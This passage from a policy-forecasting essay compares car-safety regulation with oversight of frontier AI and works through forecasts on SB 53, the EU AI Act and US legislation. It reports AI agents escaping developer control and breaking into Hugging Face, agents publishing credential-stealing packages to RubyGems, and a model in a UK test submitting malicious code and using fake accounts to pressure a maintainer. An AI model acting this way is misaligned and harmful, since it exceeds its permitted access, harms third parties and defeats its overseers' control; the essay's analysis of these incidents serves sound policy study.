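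The text of the law probably did not require OpenAI's report. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face case, and LawAI notes that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models after ChatGPT's release.

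The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that interpret "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, contains similar wording, but neither document binds a court. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model used only inside a company, although that matters less here because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the attack.

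A less famous case suggests that reporting depends heavily on the company. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A count of official reports would therefore understate how often such incidents happen, much as the driver-assistance count misses crashes that carmakers never learn about.

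### The duties Europe postponed and the ban it added

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the first deadline back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

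No incident prompted the delay, and the July break-in did not stop it. A frontier model under test broke into Hugging Face, but the postponed duties concern particular uses of AI, so the break-in had little bearing on them.

The same amendment bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude or sexual images of real people. The Commission's proposal did not include this ban. Legislators added it after a scandal that began in late December 2025, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, made sexualized images of real women and children and spread them on the social network X. The timing makes it likely that the scandal prompted the ban, although campaigners had complained about such apps for years.

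If so, the law was in force about seven months after the scandal, and the ban began to apply about eleven months after it, on 2 December 2026. That is very fast for a new legal duty. The harm had identifiable victims and few defenders, and legislators could add the ban to an amendment already under discussion. But the ban deals with a harm that was already widespread, so it gives little guidance on how quickly Europe would respond to a model that escapes its developer's control.

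### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face case has the clearest link between an event and official action. Axios reported that by 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's admission, the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company. That day, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over evidence, but it doesn't change how the company must test its models.

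In September Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organizations that check the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Both bills had been before the legislature since 2025, so the break-in did not inspire them, though it may have helped them pass.

On 18 September, 59 days after OpenAI's admission, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). In it he described his recent actions as taking place "against the backdrop" of AI agents hacking other companies and of apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. His description is better evidence that these events prompted him to act than the dates alone. The order told state agencies to study a "kill switch" for frontier models. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that this revived part of a bill he had vetoed two years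 before. The order also asked agencies to consider placing independent auditors inside AI laboratories and widening the definition of a reportable incident.

The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. They would let the state set baseline standards, order an emergency shutdown, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendations are not law, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide what happens to them.

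The other events of 2026 had weaker links to official action:

| Event | What governments did next | New duty on developers by early December |
|---|---|---|
| July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Alabama's subpoena, California's order and recommendations | None |
| July: a model attacks a real software project in a British government test | Britain's institute investigates; the prime minister calls for international principles in November | None |
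| September and October: staff leave AI companies with public warnings | US task force announced on 4 October | None |
| Autumn: AI-assisted cyberattacks rise | Official warnings | None |

In the British test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham's warning was mainly about AI that improves itself, so it is hard to say that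 the July test in particular prompted it.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. Less than three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The resignations may have contributed to this change of tone, but the break-ins and growing public concern are equally plausible causes. The task force did not impose duties on developers, and on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

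The rise in cyberattacks is too recent to judge. It was not until 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September. It said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, which is as much a reason for potential victims to improve their security as it is for new rules for AI developers.

The US government can act quickly against a developer when it already has the power. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He formally did so four days later. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to LawAI. This was a contract dispute in which the government objected to a company's restrictions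 on its own product, so it should not count as safety regulation.

### How the forecasts did

Forecasting platforms had more direct questions about AI laws than about driver-assistance rules. On 20 September 2024, nine days before Newsom's decision, traders on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a veto a 77% chance and a signature 17%, leaving about 6% for other outcomes, mainly that he would let the bill become law unsigned. The bill's chances of becoming law on two linked questions were 26% and 23%, consistent with these odds.

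| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom will veto SB 1047 | 77% | He did | 0.05 |
| SB 1047 will become law in that session | 26% | It did not | 0.07 |
| SB 1047 will become law before October 2024 | 23% | It did not | 0.05 |
| New York will have an AI safety bill in 2025, as of that June | 24% | Hochul signed one in December | 0.58, if her signature counts |
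| The US will enact an AI safety bill before 2027, as of May 2026 | 23% | Open until 31 December | 0.05 if it does not, 0.59 if it does |

The first three scores are good, but they all reflect one governor's decision. *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a discussion among forecasters, shows how a base rate could have misled them. Newsom vetoed about 15% of the bills that reached him. A forecaster who used that figure would have scored 0.72, while those who gave a veto about a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. One participant argued that Newsom was a prominent target with presidential ambitions, so a bill opposed by national Democrats and large technology companies was unlike the average bill he received.

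In New York, Manifold traders made the opposite mistake, perhaps because they gave too much weight to California's veto. The question's short title is also ambiguous, because a "bill" exists long before a governor signs it.

Market prices deserve more weight when more people trade. Polymarket's question on SB 1047 attracted 519 traders and $554,000 in bets, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. For the federal question, Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* recorded only $151.51 in trading, so one person with a few dollars could have moved the price.

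Written predictions were again harder to score. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (August 2025) described a committee vote that could decide whether Wiener's effort failed for a second year, but gave no odds. Leicht wrote in December 2024 that years of campaigning had not obviously made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. No outcome can settle that claim, because it compares the real world with one in which nobody campaigned. He also expected opponents to be more effective next time. They weakened SB 53, but it became law within ten months of his prediction.

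Leicht suggested that campaigners might have done better to wait until the risks were more tangible. The events of 2026 partly support this, since it was only after the break-in that OpenAI asked for a stronger law and Newsom returned to an idea he had vetoed. But if California had waited, it would have had no law to amend.

So far, SB 53 and the nudification ban have taken effect on schedule, while Europe's high-risk duties missed their original date. Newsom's order required recommendations by 16 November 2026. The state published them two days later, though the agencies may have submitted them on time. The order's remaining deadlines are 1 May 2027 for the criteria that safety-checking organizations must meet and 1 December 2027 for the registry of auditors.

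## How far the car record helps in forecasting AI oversight

The car record comes from one technology, mostly one country and often one company. It can still give forecasters of AI oversight a starting estimate, which they need to adjust for the differences between cars and frontier AI. The table shows how nine features are likely to affect official action on AI, compared with driver assistance. It separates first steps, such as an investigation, from binding changes.

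| Feature of frontier AI | First step | Binding change |
|---|---|---|
| No US regulator has recall powers | About the same | Slower |
| Harm is harder to see and count | Slower | Slower |
| Nobody controls the copies of some models | Slower for those models | Much slower for those models |
| Nothing corresponds to mileage data | Unclear | Unclear |
| Developers can fix hosted models remotely | About the same | Slower |
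| A few companies dominate | Faster | Unclear |
| The technology changes faster | Faster | Slower |
| Governments fear falling behind rivals | About the same | Slower in the United States |
| Some harm could be irreversible | Faster | Faster |

### Powers, visible harm and identifiable products

Tesla filed its Autopilot recall voluntarily, but knew NHTSA could eventually order one. No American agency has similar power over frontier models. States have used general laws instead. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, alleging deceptive trade practices, negligence and breaches of product-liability law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

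California moved quickly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. NHTSA took 851 days to get from opening its Autopilot investigation to a recall, but a recall binds the company, which a lawsuit alone does not. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks an injunction that could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, but the state would have to win or settle first.

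Harm from AI is also harder to see than harm from cars. A car crash leaves a wreck and usually a police report, but a model can enter a computer system without anyone noticing. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. NHTSA opened its BlueCruise case after two similar crashes, but outsiders can't judge whether the OpenAI incidents are similar or serious enough to justify action, because OpenAI has allegedly refused to give details of every incident it knows about.

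Companies have good reasons to keep such information to themselves. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes a US government program for sharing information on cyber threats, in which many firms enrolled but few shared anything useful. The paper suggests aviation as a better model. Airlines and manufacturers give incident reports to Mitre, a research organization, which circulates them anonymously. Anonymity might bring in more reports about AI, but forecasters would find it harder to predict action against a particular company.

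A recall also needs a product and someone responsible for it. A model that runs on its developer's servers has both, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with deepfake tools, which people had copied thousands of times before any regulator took responsibility for them. After adjusting for media attention and tool availability, the paper found that deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of its data. The car record therefore probably overstates how well officials could control downloadable models.

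### What media reports miss and mileage reveals

Abraham and colleagues also tested whether news-based records give a reliable picture of self-driving incidents. In 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. Their fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for much of the average delay. The average may also include follow-up articles about incidents that were already public, so it does not measure how long incidents stayed secret.

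Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report collisions within ten days and disclose the miles they drive, so the state's records can be used to check the news-based database. The researchers found that monthly incidents in the database and collisions in the state's records had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised the correlation to 0.20.

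They then sorted each month into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents to frequent and uncontrolled ones. The two records put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning complete agreement:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The researchers say the overlap is 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The error may be in the dates, and it is unlikely to explain such weak agreement.

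The Cruise case shows how a news-based record can mislead. When the company stopped its driverless taxis in October 2023, media coverage surged and the database's measure of risk rose, but Cruise's collisions fell to nearly zero. A forecaster relying on the database would have thought the danger was growing just after California had taken the taxis off the road.

Mileage data made it possible to calculate a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents:

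39 / 23.4 = 1.67 incidents per million miles

The monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. The researchers concluded that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explained the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The incident count also appears to include incidents outside California and incidents involving supervised Teslas, and the state's mileage figures leave out both. The data therefore do not establish that the cars became safer.

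Frontier AI has no agreed unit of use comparable to the mile driven. One could count prompts, completed tasks or agent hours, and each might give a different trend. Without such a measure, people may think AI is becoming more dangerous when they are only using it more. That could lead officials to act early or give companies a reason to dispute the need for action. A determined regulator can still act without this data, as NHTSA did when it pursued Autopilot without knowing the system's crash rate.

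### Remote fixes, concentration, speed, competition and irreversible harm

A developer can fix a hosted model for every user at once. Quick fixes reduce the pressure for formal action, as they did in the Williston and remote-summoning cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its own safety rules after its agents escaped. Such voluntary changes may protect people sooner than a law would, but they also make one seem less urgent.

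With few frontier developers, officials know whom to contact and should be able to start quickly. Abraham and colleagues note that Uber suspended testing within nine days of the death in Tempe. The effect on binding rules is less clear, because a small industry is easier to supervise but its companies can afford to lobby and litigate.

The pace of change is a bigger problem for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had released newer models by mid-September. NHTSA's preliminary evaluations often last more than a year, long enough for an AI model to become obsolete. New capabilities will probably prompt more inquiries, but rules that depend on technical details may be out of date before they take effect. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and others call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed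 to serious risks.

Competition with China gives American politicians a reason to avoid strict rules. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer warn that conflicting state laws could let China move ahead. But China drafted a compulsory driver-assistance standard within six months of the Xiaomi crash, even while treating self-driving cars as a strategic industry. This weakens the argument that competing with China means avoiding regulation, though it doesn't address Frazier and Thierer's case for one national framework.

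The possibility of irreversible harm is the best reason to expect rules before an accident. Bommasani and colleagues warned California that powerful AI could cause such harm, though they acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely it is. Car regulators could study one crash and try to prevent the next, but that approach fails if the first AI disaster is too large to recover from. California and New York passed their laws before the July break-in, which suggests that legislators will sometimes act on this argument. But the car record includes no comparable disaster, so it provides no base rate for how governments would respond to one.

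### What Cummings, R Street and Leicht conclude

Missy Cummings asked a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles weeks before Joshua Brown died in Williston. She later advised NHTSA, and in 2023 she wrote *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* for IEEE Spectrum. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that automation replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes, which are harder to find before they cause harm. In one crash, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software used the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's lidar, a laser sensor, had located the bus correctly, but the software rejected the reading. Cummings thinks companies can't predict all such failures and will cut corners if left to police themselves. She wants regulators to set operating limits and issue permits, but she opposes banning or even pausing AI.

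Her own evidence also shows how hard it is to judge risk from complaints. She cited hundreds of reports of Teslas braking for no apparent reason, but NHTSA closed that case in 2026 without finding a crash. Her description of language models as guessing machines without judgment fits today's systems less well, after what Ziosi and others call "striking advances" in mathematics and coding. That does not weaken her case for oversight. In 2023 she contrasted a language model that "may give you nonsense" with a car that can kill you, but models now act on computer systems as well as produce text. A harder problem, which she raises herself, is that government lacks technical staff, and a permit system needs officials who can assess applications well. She proposes better pay and training, which would take time.

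Frazier and Thierer draw nearly the opposite lesson. They point out that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass its self-driving bills. Some of those people might have lived if driverless cars had spread sooner. Officials can easily overlook such deaths because nobody can identify the people a delayed technology would have saved. Frazier and Thierer therefore argue that "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance." They want Congress to stop states from regulating the development of leading AI models.

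Delay did harm, but less than the death toll suggests. If driverless cars had taken over 1% of driving and prevented every death in that share, they would have saved about 2,780 people over the seven years. The R Street Institute acknowledges that opponents of the bills aren't to blame for all the deaths. Its claim that driverless cars are much safer than human drivers is also about today's cars, not those being tested when Congress was considering the bills, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The claim doesn't cover driver assistance either, for which the IIHS found no reduction in crash rates.

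Policymakers can rely on real-world results only if someone reports them. California's incident-reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so officials depended on the companies to disclose it. Results are also a poor guide to irreversible harm. Still, by R Street's own standard, policymakers should now consider the break-ins of 2026 as evidence.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warns campaigners not to count on a disaster to win support for their proposals. He argues that safeguards may prevent small accidents until a determined group causes a very large one. People may fail to recognize AI's part in a cyberattack or a pandemic until public attention has moved on. The first scandal may instead concern a lesser issue, such as deepfakes, and lead to rules that do little about frontier models. He thinks near-misses attract too little attention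 to change policy, and that later shocks may have less effect once politicians have taken sides.

The break-in at Hugging Face partly contradicts him. It caused no known injuries, yet it led to subpoenas, a lawsuit and an executive order. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that its cause also became public within days. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told the magazine that the attack should be a wake-up call.

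But by early December no government had responded with a new safety duty on frontier developers. This is what we would expect if Leicht is right. Europe's ban on nudification apps also fits his warning that a scandal may produce rules on a different problem.

Some people think California would have been better prepared if it had not vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have advanced state AI policy by roughly two years. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. Nobody can test what the bill would have achieved, but the dispute supports Leicht's advice to prepare before a shock.

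### Three forecasts worked step by step

The figures below illustrate a method, with 6 December 2026 as the starting date. The calculation converts a base rate *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the odds by one factor for the reasons to lower the estimate and another for the reasons to raise it, and converts the result back into a probability. The factors are judgments, so the last two rows show how the result changes when they vary.

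| Step | First SB 53 penalty by 31 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties apply on 2 December 2027 | Binding US statute by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 83% | 10% |
| Base odds | 0.11 | 5.0 | 0.11 |
| Factor for reasons to lower | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Factor for reasons to raise | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Final odds | 0.14 | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| Probability | 12% | 64% | 17% |
| Combined factor, low to high | 0.5 to 3 | 0.165 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 3.9 |
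| Range | 5% to 25% | 45% to 80% | 7% to 30% |

**A first penalty under SB 53.** The forecast comes true if, by the deadline, a court judgment or public settlement requires a frontier developer to pay a civil penalty for violating SB 53. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own safety framework, makes prohibited deceptive statements, or fails to publish or report what the law requires. A penalty under another law would not count, even for the same incident.

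The deadline is 390 days away. Of NHTSA's seven preliminary evaluations and California's cases against Tesla and Cruise, only the Cruise case produced a binding result within 390 days of its start. The Cruise case depended on a permit that frontier developers don't need, so it should be excluded. With no such results in the remaining eight cases, Laplace's rule gives a (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 10% chance of a binding result by the deadline.

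One reason to go lower is that no enforcement case under SB 53 is publicly known. The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws instead. A developer could also challenge SB 53, as xAI challenged another California law that requires companies to disclose their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI considered the law unconstitutional and asked a court to block it.

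There are stronger reasons to raise the estimate. Bonta is already suing OpenAI, and a settlement could include an SB 53 penalty. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice alleged that OpenAI broke the law. Its first complaint, reported in February by Fortune (2026), was that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The second, reported in September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), was that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee has also said it is unclear whether any company is complying. A claim under SB 53 by June 2027 would justify raising the estimate to perhaps 35%, while a court order blocking the law would cut it to about 2%.

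The forecast about Europe's duties for high-risk AI comes true if the duties now due on 2 December 2027, including those for hiring software, legally apply that day. It fails if the EU postpones the main duties for any covered use, but not if enforcement is weak.

The base rate comes from four EU measures that started on their set dates: distraction warnings, crash recorders, duties for general-purpose models and the nudification ban. Laplace's rule of succession gives a (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 83% chance that the next measure will also start on time. The sample excludes the high-risk duties because their earlier delay is the main reason to lower this estimate, and including them would count that delay twice.

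Late technical standards delayed the duties once and could do so again, but a second delay would need new legislation. The first took about eight months from proposal to law, so at that speed a second would have to be proposed by early April 2027. If the Commission proposes a delay by then, the estimate should fall to perhaps 25%. If it has proposed nothing by the end of June, an estimate of about 85% would be reasonable.

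**A federal statute** counts only if it becomes law by the deadline and places at least one enforceable safety duty on frontier developers, such as testing models or reporting incidents. The duty can be a clause in a larger law. An executive order, a voluntary agreement or a law that only overrides state laws would not count.

According to the R Street Institute, Congress has gone nine years without passing a national framework for driverless cars. That suggests a yearly chance of passage of (0 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 9%, or about 10% over nearly 13 months. But Congress ordered an impaired-driving rule in 2021 as part of an infrastructure law, and counting that as a success would roughly double the base rate.

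The break-in and a bipartisan draft bill are reasons to raise the estimate. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reported that the bill, the Great American AI Act, would require developers of leading models to disclose risks. Companies that want Congress to override state laws might accept that requirement in exchange.

The White House is the main reason for caution. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives met President Trump at the end of September and endorsed a federal approach based on industry self-regulation. A new Congress also begins in January 2027, so unfinished bills will have to be reintroduced. If either chamber passed a qualifying bill by September 2027, the estimate might rise to 45%. It should go no higher without Senate support,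 because the self-driving bill passed the House in 2017 but never became law.

If all three probabilities were exactly right, the expected average Brier score would be about 0.16. Three outcomes are too few to test the method, so a much worse score would not by itself prove it wrong. The forecasts about California and Congress are also linked, because a federal statute early in 2027 would make a first SB 53 penalty less likely. SB 53 lets developers comply by meeting federal standards that the state accepts as equivalent or stricter, and Congress could override the law entirely.
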